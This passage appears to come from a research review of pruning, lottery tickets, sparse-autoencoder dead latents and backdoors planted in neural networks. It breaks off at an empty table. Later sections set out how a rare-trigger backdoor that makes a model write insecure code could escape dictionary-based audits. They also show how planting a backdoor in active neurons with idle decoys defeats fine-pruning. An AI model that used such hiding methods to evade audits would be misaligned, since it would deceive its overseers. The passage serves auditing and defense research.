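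For example, if three of a ticket's weights start at 0.02, −0.31 and 0.11, they can start at 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 instead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training can easily change a weight's size but cannot easily move it through zero to the opposite sign.

These were small networks, and a later study found that signs alone were not enough. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) traces the conflict to normalization layers, which rescale the values inside a network. The scaling weights in these layers are nearly always positive, so their signs carry almost no information, but their sizes may matter a great deal. Oh and colleagues changed the training procedure so that the pruned network would tolerate a reset of these layers. They could then copy its pattern of connections and its signs to a new random network, which trained to nearly the full network's accuracy.

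They took these signs from the end of training, not the beginning. The new network had no lucky starting weights of its own. It got the useful information from a network that had already learned the task, so the result weakens the lottery picture.

### Subnetworks that work without training

Zhou and colleagues also applied a pruning pattern to a network whose weights were still random. An untrained network classifies about 10 percent of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance. After they removed the weights that training would have left small, accuracy rose to nearly 40 percent. It reached 80 percent when they also removed weights that would have changed sign, and as much as 86 percent when they then replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign.

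Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched for such subnetworks in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They gave every weight a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. A weight's score rose when its contribution would have moved the next neuron in a direction that lowers the error. Training changed only the scores, never the weights, and an unused weight could return if its score rose enough. In a large image network with random weights, the search found a subnetwork that matched ResNet-34, a smaller trained network, on ImageNet.

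Although researchers call these subnetworks "untrained", the training data determine which weights to keep. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) calls them "strong tickets" and calls subnetworks that still need training "weak tickets".

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that strong tickets exist. For any ReLU network with weights of limited size, a random network with twice the depth and enough width almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function.

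The proof builds each weight in the target network out of random ones. Suppose the target network multiplies an input x by 0.3. In the random network, one path might multiply x by 0.5, apply ReLU and multiply by 0.6. This gives 0.3x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another path might multiply x by −0.6, apply ReLU and multiply by −0.5, which gives 0.3x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. If pruning leaves only these two paths, their outputs add up to 0.3x for every input. A wide enough random network almost certainly contains two paths close to these.

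The proof does not give a practical way to find the subnetwork. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can find the best one for every dataset. They also show that removing whole neurons is much less powerful than removing individual weights. In a network with one hidden layer, removing neurons achieves no more than leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the output weights.

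Strong tickets exist in language networks too. Shen, Yao and colleagues (*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, 2021) built all the layers of a translation model from one layer of random weights by removing different weights for each layer. With word embeddings from a trained model, the model reached 98 percent of a small trained transformer's score on one translation test.

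A large enough random network contains subnetworks for nearly every behavior, including harmful ones, so the existence of a harmful subnetwork is not evidence that training will select it.

### Language models have many usable subnetworks

Researchers have found tickets in transformers by rewinding to a point several steps into training, according to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025). More recently, researchers have studied which weights a language model needs to change when it learns something new after pretraining.

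*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged even when it is free to change them all. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) cite earlier work that puts the share that changes at 5 to 30 percent. To test whether the choice of weights matters, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and on sorting names, using rewards from automatic checks of the answers. In each run, they allowed only a random 1 percent of the weights to change.

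Training only a random selection of weights worked at least as well as training every weight for nearly all of the 20 selections tried. Training as few as 0.05 percent of the weights gave results close to full training, but results fell sharply at about 0.01 percent, or 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that the number of trainable weights matters much more than which ones they are. They suggest that each training step needs to change the model in only a few independent ways, and that almost any large enough set of weights can produce those changes.

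These subnetworks are not lottery tickets in the original sense, because the other 99 percent of the weights stayed in the model and still contributed to its output. The restricted runs also needed much higher learning rates and collapsed more often.

If the finding holds more widely, fine-tuning could put a new hidden behavior in almost any part of a model, so there would be no special reason to look for it in idle units.

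### What the removed weights were doing

Pruning normally sets removed weights to zero. Zhou and colleagues instead froze them at their random starting values in small networks, and the networks usually did worse. They then set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it toward zero, and froze the other removed weights at their starting values. This worked as well as ordinary pruning, and better when they removed many weights. Setting weights to zero therefore seems to help partly because it finishes a change that training had begun. Many of the removed weights were losers that were still shrinking.

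Other removed weights were useful, but only on some inputs. Average accuracy can hide this. If 1 percent of test images are of an unusual kind, accuracy on them can fall from 80 to 20 percent while overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such concealed losses. They trained 30 ImageNet networks without pruning and 30 more at each of four pruning levels, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. They also tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. For each class, they checked whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than the overall average. For each image, they checked whether the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from that among the 30 uncompressed ones.

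| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Images affected, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

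Removing 70 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes changed by significantly more or less than that. Some classes did better than the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

The smaller numbers in the table are weaker evidence. Hooker and colleagues used a 5 percent significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would look affected by chance. The counts for 30 percent pruning and 16-bit weights are barely above that. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 changes a network very little, yet about 4 percent of images count as affected. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between groups of networks.

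Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning. This is true when both methods shrink the network by a similar amount. Storing 32-bit weights in 8 bits makes a network about four times smaller, much like removing 75 percent of its weights. It affected 119 classes, while removing 70 percent of the weights affected 372. Quantization is not clearly better when both methods reduce overall accuracy by the same amount. The fixed-point 8-bit networks had the same average accuracy as the networks with 30 percent of their weights removed, but quantization affected more classes.

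The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified about 40 percent of them correctly, compared with 77 percent of all images. This is partly due to how the team selected them, since a small change is most likely to alter an answer that was already uncertain. The team also asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images. About 20 percent of the affected images had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9 percent of the others, and a changed answer on a mislabeled image does not necessarily mean the network lost an ability. The affected images also showed several objects more often, at 59 percent compared with 40 percent.

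Other results are better evidence of real losses on unusual inputs. In a collection of celebrity photographs, pruning disproportionately affected images with rare attributes. Pruning also did more harm when image quality was unusual. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy, relative to the original networks, by about 5 percent on ordinary images and by 40 percent on images with one kind of artificial noise.

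Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use much of their extra capacity for atypical examples. Their experiment doesn't show that the removed weights had stored the ability to handle those examples. The researchers pruned the networks during training, so the smaller networks may never have learned to do it.

### What pruned language models lose

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated this kind of test with text. They trained two older kinds of language network, BERT and BiLSTM, on four classification tasks, using eight pruning methods at five levels. They trained each combination 30 times and did the same for the unpruned networks, for a total of 9,840 runs.

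In one task, the networks judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A woman is painting a mural of a woman's face", the unpruned networks correctly answered that "There is a woman painting" follows, but the pruned ones answered that it contradicts the first sentence.

When the researchers removed BERT's smallest weights and then trained it further, the most common answer on this task changed for 3 percent of the test examples at 20 percent pruning, 6 percent at 50 percent, and 16 percent at 90 percent. Even when average accuracy fell only slightly, accuracy on these examples fell much more. The affected texts were longer and harder to read than the rest. In the two tasks where Tropeano and colleagues checked, these texts were spread across common and rare categories alike, except for the most common one.

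A text can be rare without being hard. For example, a backdoor trigger, an input that sets off a deliberately planted behavior, might be a fixed phrase that is rare but very easy to recognize. Losses on long, difficult texts are therefore weak evidence of whether pruning would remove the response to such a phrase.

Larger language models can lose facts while their average predictions hardly change. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes results from LLM-KICK, a benchmark for compressed models. With every pruning method tested, removing only 25 to 30 percent of the weights significantly reduced performance on tasks that require knowledge, although perplexity barely rose. One family of methods removes a fixed number of weights from every small block. Models pruned this way lost over 97 percent of their accuracy on a test of factual questions, while their perplexity remained reasonable.

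*LLMs can Compress LLMs* also cites evidence that pruning can make a model better at following instructions. A compressed model may therefore behave better or worse than the original, so safety tests of the original don't automatically apply to it.

Models also rarely use the text they have memorized. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), researchers removed attention heads that seemed redundant on a set of Wikipedia articles. The models then reproduced far fewer training passages word for word, while perplexity on the articles stayed the same or improved. The researchers chose the heads and measured perplexity using the same articles, so other abilities could also have disappeared unnoticed.

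A control experiment casts doubt on the idea that redundant heads store the memorized passages. When the researchers removed heads from GPT-2-XL at random, the model reproduced only 330 memorized passages, compared with 473 after targeted removal. Random removal also raised its perplexity from 10 to 147, so it had become much worse at ordinary text. Word-for-word recall may simply be fragile, because one wrong token breaks it.

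*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that pruning all layers reduced memorization more than pruning selected layers did. This would make sense if the memorized passages were spread across the network. Pruning only the attention layers damaged ordinary predictions more than pruning the deeper layers did.

### Small average effects and hidden behavior

Average loss, like average accuracy, can hide a large effect on a few inputs. Suppose removing a set of weights raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million and has no effect on the rest. The probability of the correct token then falls by a factor of about 22,000 in the affected cases, but the average loss rises by only 0.00001. A perplexity of 10 would rise to 10.0001.

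The results on facts and memorized passages suggest that some rare abilities depend on weights that pruning methods rank low. Training rewarded those abilities because recalling a fact or passage reduced the error whenever it appeared in the training data. None of these studies looked for or found harmful behavior. A harmful behavior would need its own reason to develop, such as training data that reward it or someone who plants it.

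Such a behavior would not necessarily end up in low-ranked weights either. Most of these methods rank weights by their size or by their effect on a sample of data, and a response to a rare trigger can depend on large weights. It can also share weights with ordinary abilities, and pruning would then keep it. Researchers have nevertheless tried pruning as a defense against backdoors, assuming that a planted behavior depends on units that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

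## Sparse dictionaries: how learned features compete and which go missing

Activity counts and pruning both examine the model's own neurons and weights. If the response to a rare trigger is a pattern across many busy neurons, neither method will isolate it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to separate such patterns by rewriting each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's entries, called latents, compete during training much as neurons do, and many die. An auditor who uses a dictionary needs to know which concepts fail to get a latent.

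### One activation, step by step

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. Let x be the list of numbers in the model's residual stream on one token. The SAE first computes how strongly each latent fires, then rebuilds x from the latents that fired:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction that latent i adds, w_i and b_i are its incoming weights and bias, and b is a constant offset. Training minimizes

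loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes each active latent in proportion to how much it adds to the reconstruction, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each latent's incoming weights equal its direction, the biases are −3.5, −4.5 and −0.05, and the offset b is zero. The weighted sums plus biases are −0.5, −0.5 and 4.95, so only the third latent fires. The SAE outputs 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96). The squared error is 0.0025 and, with λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.495.

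The third latent wins because it has a smaller penalty. The first two latents could have rebuilt x just as well by firing at about 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been about 0.7.

The losing latents are inactive, so they get zero gradient from this token, just as an inactive ReLU neuron would. A latent that loses on every token gets no training signal from this loss and is dead.

Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with top-k selection, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Latents then compete directly for a fixed number of places. A latent can have a positive sum on every token and still die because it never ranks among the top k.

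### Why latents die

The sparsity penalty pushes down the activation of every latent that fires, whether or not the latent is useful. A latent that starts in a random direction may reduce the reconstruction error too little to offset this push, so it stops firing before training makes it useful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) call this "a constant struggle" in SAE training.

Neel Nanda apparently observed the process partway through. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, he trained 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. He found no completely dead latents, but about 60 percent fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These rare latents contributed very little to the reconstruction, and their incoming weights nearly all pointed the same way. He also found one input on which 95 percent of them fired together.

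A commenter on the post suggested that these latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so as it dies and fires less often, they change more slowly. Anthropic later proposed that the shared direction arose because some of the model's neurons were weakly active across the whole dataset, which gave the SAE a few nearly constant inputs. By weighting those inputs negatively, a latent could lower its sum on every token, as if it had a second negative bias.

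Other latents are dead before training begins. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) used the same SAE settings on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 percent did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to outlier dimensions, which have a large and nearly constant value on every input.

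Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets 10 added to its sum and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets 10 subtracted and never fires. Norton found that the same kind of offset kills ReLU neurons.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it. For a test on 100,000 inputs, they derive the share of latents that are dead at the start:

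share whose sum is never positive = Φ(−4.26/γ)

share that never reaches the top k ≈ Φ(t − 4.26/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and t depends on how many latents compete for the k places. For 64 places and 8,192 latents, t is about 2.42. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the formulas give 39 and 98 percent. The second formula is accurate only for γ above about 3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second.

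Training can revive these latents, but only as the SAE's offset b slowly learns the average activation. In tests with a high γ, 75 to 90 percent of the latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Subtracting the average activation before training worked much better. On AlphaFold3, it cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98 percent to under 5 percent.

Outliers are probably not the main cause of dead latents in language models. For every language model they tested, Simon and colleagues found settings that left no dead latents. Other groups have had many dead latents in language-model dictionaries, but they used different dictionary sizes and training methods.

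### Bringing dead latents back

Researchers have tried three main ways to give dead latents a training signal. Resampling periodically replaces a dead latent's weights with new ones that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients train dead latents on what they would contribute if they fired. An auxiliary loss called AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the live ones leave, much as the 1990 method described earlier trained each group of units on what the previous groups had missed.

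Ghost gradients show how little researchers understood these fixes at first. Anthropic found that a bug had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and that the bug improved the results. Ghost gradients helped considerably on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* credited them with leaving very few dead latents, but added that a smaller dictionary can have the same effect.

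A later recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread omits both resampling and ghost gradients. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength over the first 5 percent of training, which gives latents time to become useful. Fewer than 1 percent were dead at the end. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also describes a method that leaves very few dead latents, and applies it to GPT-4 by training a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens.

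Simon and colleagues found that AuxK helps latents recover faster if they lose the top-k competition, but not if their sums are always negative. In their worst cases, at least 75 percent of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

A different approach changes the penalty so that fewer latents die. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod add a penalty on squared activations. The ordinary penalty is the same whether one latent fires at 2 or two nearly identical latents fire at 1 each. The squared penalty is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it favors spreading the activation across both latents. They also adjust each latent's ordinary penalty according to its average activity.

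They tested this on artificial data made from 1,024 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, with 16 directions active at a time. When the directions were independent, every method worked reasonably well. When all the directions shared a large common part, so that they were nearly parallel, top-k training killed 97.7 percent of latents, compared with 40.9 percent for the new method. The new method also explained 51 percent of the variation in the data, compared with 47 percent for top-k.

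The results on real models are less one-sided:

| Model and number of latents active per token | Dead with top-k | Dead with new method | Variation explained with top-k | Variation explained with new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M, about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

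On Llama the new method kept far more latents alive but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the top-k SAEs without AuxK or any other revival method, so the comparison overstates how many latents would die in normal use.

Keeping latents alive does not guarantee that they represent rare concepts. Chaudhry and colleagues use a formula that gives the largest penalty, up to ten times the usual one, to the latents with the lowest average activity. A latent for a very rare concept has low average activity, however useful it is when the concept appears. Nanda's resampling had a similar problem. He replaced every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, and he acknowledges that this prevented the SAE from learning truly rare features.

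### Dead latents and dead neurons

A dead latent can't hold any of the model's behavior, because the SAE is a measuring tool and the model runs without it. A dead neuron, however, is part of the model and may still respond to inputs that the test sample lacks.

An SAE trained on a model whose neurons are all active can still end up with mostly dead latents, because it was poorly initialized or had more latents than its training could put to use. The share of dead latents therefore shows how much of the dictionary is unused, but it doesn't directly measure how much of the model's own capacity is idle.

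Counts of dead latents depend on the sample too. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that many latents it had counted as dead still fired, but too rarely for its test to detect.

### Splitting and absorption

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent new concepts, while others divide a concept that a smaller dictionary represents with one latent. Researchers call this division feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Near the region they examined, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in that part of the smallest one.

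Feature absorption is a bigger problem for auditors, because a latent's description can look accurate even though the latent fails to fire on some of the cases the description covers. Chanin and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The sparsity penalty can cause absorption, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose the model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever the text mentions a dog. A dictionary with one latent for each concept uses both latents on the word "dog", for a total activation of 2. If the dog latent's direction points halfway between the two concepts, it can rebuild the model's activation exactly on its own by firing at √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty by 29 percent.

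The animal latent then fires for cats, horses and sheep but not for dogs. Someone who reads its strongest examples would reasonably label it "animal" and might use it to check whether a text mentions an animal. A latent for deception could have the same gap if a more specific latent had absorbed one common kind of deception. The model's representation of deception would be intact, but a monitor that used only the general latent would miss that kind.

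### Two runs, two dictionaries

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that two SAEs trained from different random starting weights often learn different latents in models with massive activations, the extremely large values that a few dimensions take on certain tokens. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. If latents corresponded closely to the model's own features, the two SAEs should have found mostly the same ones.

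Massive activations can put up to 99.9 percent of all variation along a single direction. An SAE can build that direction from many different combinations of latents, and the combination differs between training runs. Those latents dominate importance rankings because the variation along that direction is so large.

The same direction can make a poor dictionary look nearly perfect. Only about 0.12 percent of the total variation lay outside the dominant direction, so one dictionary could miss 33 percent of that remainder and still explain 99.96 percent of the total.

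Delisle and Tan solve this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that also appeared in a second run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore an artifact of training, and auditors who rank latents by importance should check for it. Both runs can still leave out the same rare concepts, so agreement between them does not show that a dictionary is complete.

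### Which concepts go missing

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them, even in their largest dictionary.

To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they searched for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, checking 100 to 200 examples in each category. They compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The other three categories showed a similar pattern.

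A concept had a 50% chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The last two columns below apply that rule to the published dictionary sizes and the shares of latents that were dead.

| Total latents | Dead (silent on 10 million tokens) | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million | Just under 1 in 1.0 million |
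| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million | Just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million | Just under 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so dead latents limit how rare a concept the dictionary can represent.

Some of the 65 percent may be working latents for the rarest concepts. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43 percent chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test could have classed such a latent as dead.

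Rare concepts compete for latents with finer versions of common ones, which helps explain the pattern. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens, and a latent for it would lower the loss by 100 each time. The average reduction is 0.0000001 per token. Suppose another concept appears once in 10,000 tokens, and splitting its latent in two would lower the loss by only 0.1 each time. The average reduction is then 0.00001 per token, which is 100 times larger, so an SAE with one spare latent will lower its loss more by splitting the common concept.

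Templeton and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought their dictionaries were likely orders of magnitude short of a complete list of features. They said that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

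### Auditing a model for a trigger that has no latent

Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain made-up product name, and the name appears once in a billion tokens. Even 40 billion tokens of SAE training data, the amount used for the GPT-4 dictionary, would contain the name only about 40 times. By the rule above, a dictionary with 12 million live latents would be very unlikely to have one for that name.

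An auditor who reads the description of every latent finds nothing about the product name. Ordinary test prompts don't contain it, so they reveal nothing either. Even if the auditor tries the name, the SAE will represent it with common latents, perhaps for software, brand names and capital letters. Whatever distinguishes this name from other product names ends up in the reconstruction error.

The auditor could examine that error, but it is large on ordinary text too. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variation in its activations unexplained. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the output of a leading SAE usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. SAEs have improved since then, but this shows how much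 a dictionary can miss even when it explains most of the variation.

A dictionary can capture a concept even when it has no single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A trigger could likewise appear as an unusual combination of common latents, which an auditor would have to notice among an enormous number of possible combinations.

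The behavior might also be easier to detect than its trigger. Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent that fires on code with security flaws, and a similar latent could fire when the model in this example starts writing insecure code. But it would fire only on prompts that contain the trigger, so the auditor would still need to find such a prompt or monitor the model after release. Descriptions of latents can also mislead. Another latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on discussions of backdoors, but this isn't evidence that the model has a backdoor.

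Auditors can partly compensate by choosing the SAE's training data. If they suspect that triggers look like product names, they can add text that contains many of them. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on general text that included no conversations in Claude's chat format. Many latents still fired sensibly in such conversations, and some responded to images, so a dictionary can work beyond its training data. But a concept that appears mainly in those conversations would have had little chance of getting its own latent.

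### The dispute over whether dictionaries are needed

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2023, Anthropic argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in its one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The next year, Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen latents were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. For 82 percent of the latents they checked, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most of these latents weren't copies of neurons.

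The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things, from superposition, which is only one possible cause. People in this debate often use the same name for both.

Cammarata accepts that neurons can look polysemantic but proposes another cause, recursive generalization, in which a developing neuron extends its response to related things. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

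Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Earlier studies mostly looked at which texts activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output and found that this contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of them represent related concepts. Arora and colleagues use gradients to estimate which neurons matter for a given output and trace circuits through them, without training an SAE first.

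Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The predictions covered only strong activations, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

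Cammarata himself says the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one treats as a single job. inneratom-ai found that the neurons in expert networks look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

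*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the main directions of variation explained its behavior more completely and clearly than its neurons did. This result may not carry over to modern models if Cammarata is right about the flaws of old image networks.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where many features must share relatively few dimensions, but not in feed-forward neurons, where interference would add too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be readable even though the residual stream is not. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, so the new results on neurons don't directly contradict theirs. Linsefors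 also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

For rare behaviors, the choice of test inputs matters more than any of these averages. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the studies of neurons used and proposes repeating the studies with gibberish, jailbreaks and "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely. A neuron with one clear function on ordinary text might do something else on these inputs.

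Neurons have one advantage over latents. A concept can be too rare to get a latent, but a complete list of neurons includes even those whose inputs are rare. A neuron's description can still be incomplete, though. The "John" neuron mentioned earlier already had an automated description of when it fires, but Shone and Dunlap point out that this description doesn't mention John.

Full inventories are also becoming less central to the field. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into all their components. The team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. Researchers can investigate a known incident by starting from the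 input that caused it, but they usually have no such input when searching for a hidden behavior.

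## Planted behaviors: where they sit and whether further training removes them

Researchers usually don't know which inputs trigger the hidden behavior they are looking for, so many study behaviors they planted themselves. They call a model with a planted behavior a model organism, after the flies and mice biologists breed for experiments. Many model organisms contain a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input.

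Because the researchers know the trigger, they can measure how often the behavior appears with and without it. They can also switch off units to see which ones carry the behavior, or train the model further and check whether the behavior is still there.

If a model organism passes every test that lacks the trigger but misbehaves when the trigger appears, then models can hide behaviors, and passing such tests doesn't show that a model is safe. We can't infer from a model organism how often hidden behaviors arise when nobody plants them.

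Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to find. Researchers often add them by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. This can leave strong traces of the examples' topic in the model's activations. Mixing ordinary text into the examples removes most of those traces, so a behavior learned during more varied training could be harder to spot.

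### Fine-pruning and backdoors in idle neurons

The idea that backdoors use idle neurons comes from image recognition. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*Fine-Pruning*, 2018) considered a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a network. The customer can check accuracy on clean inputs, those without the trigger, but only the company knows the trigger. An earlier study had found that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay inactive on clean ones. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in face and speech recognition.

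They rebuilt three known backdoors:

- A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person.
- A speech network classified each spoken digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise.
- A traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a sticky note on them.

On clean inputs, the three networks were 98, 99 and 85 percent accurate, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect them.

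The defense starts with pruning. The customer runs the network on clean inputs, records each neuron's average activity, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. The customer then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4 percent loss of accuracy, pruning alone had cut the backdoor's success rate from 99 percent to 0 for face recognition, from 77 to 13 percent for speech recognition, and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic sign recognition. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where a "neuron" is a filter that the network applies across the whole image.

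The first neurons pruned were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, and removing them changed nothing. The backdoors failed only after 68 to 82 percent of the layer was gone, when accuracy on clean inputs was still close to normal. So even where backdoors used neurons that were idle on clean inputs, many other idle neurons played no part, and counting them all would have greatly overstated how much of the layer the backdoors used.

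### The same backdoors in busy neurons

Liu and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor without using idle neurons. They removed the idle neurons from a clean network, trained the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and put the removed neurons back as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs activated the same small group of neurons. In the face network, about 84 percent of the layer was inactive for both kinds of input.

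Pruning by activity no longer worked. In the face network, accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23 percent before the backdoor weakened. In the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13 percent now lowered accuracy by 55 percent instead of 4.

One neuron can serve both normal and planted behavior because a ReLU neuron's output can be any positive number. A trigger can push the output higher than clean inputs do, and later layers can respond to the difference. A trigger can also work by silencing neurons that clean inputs normally activate. In both cases, the neurons look ordinary in a count of how often each one activates.

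This test undermines the assumption behind the defense because it shows that a backdoor can work without idle neurons. A backdoor may still end up in them if nothing steers it elsewhere.

### What clean training changes

Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues explain this with the zero-gradient argument, in which neurons that stay inactive on clean data get no gradient from it, so training doesn't change them. Fine-tuning should then fail against backdoors in those neurons and work better against backdoors in neurons that clean data activates, a prediction that can be checked directly against their results.

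| Network | Where the backdoor sits | Success with no defense | After fine-tuning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
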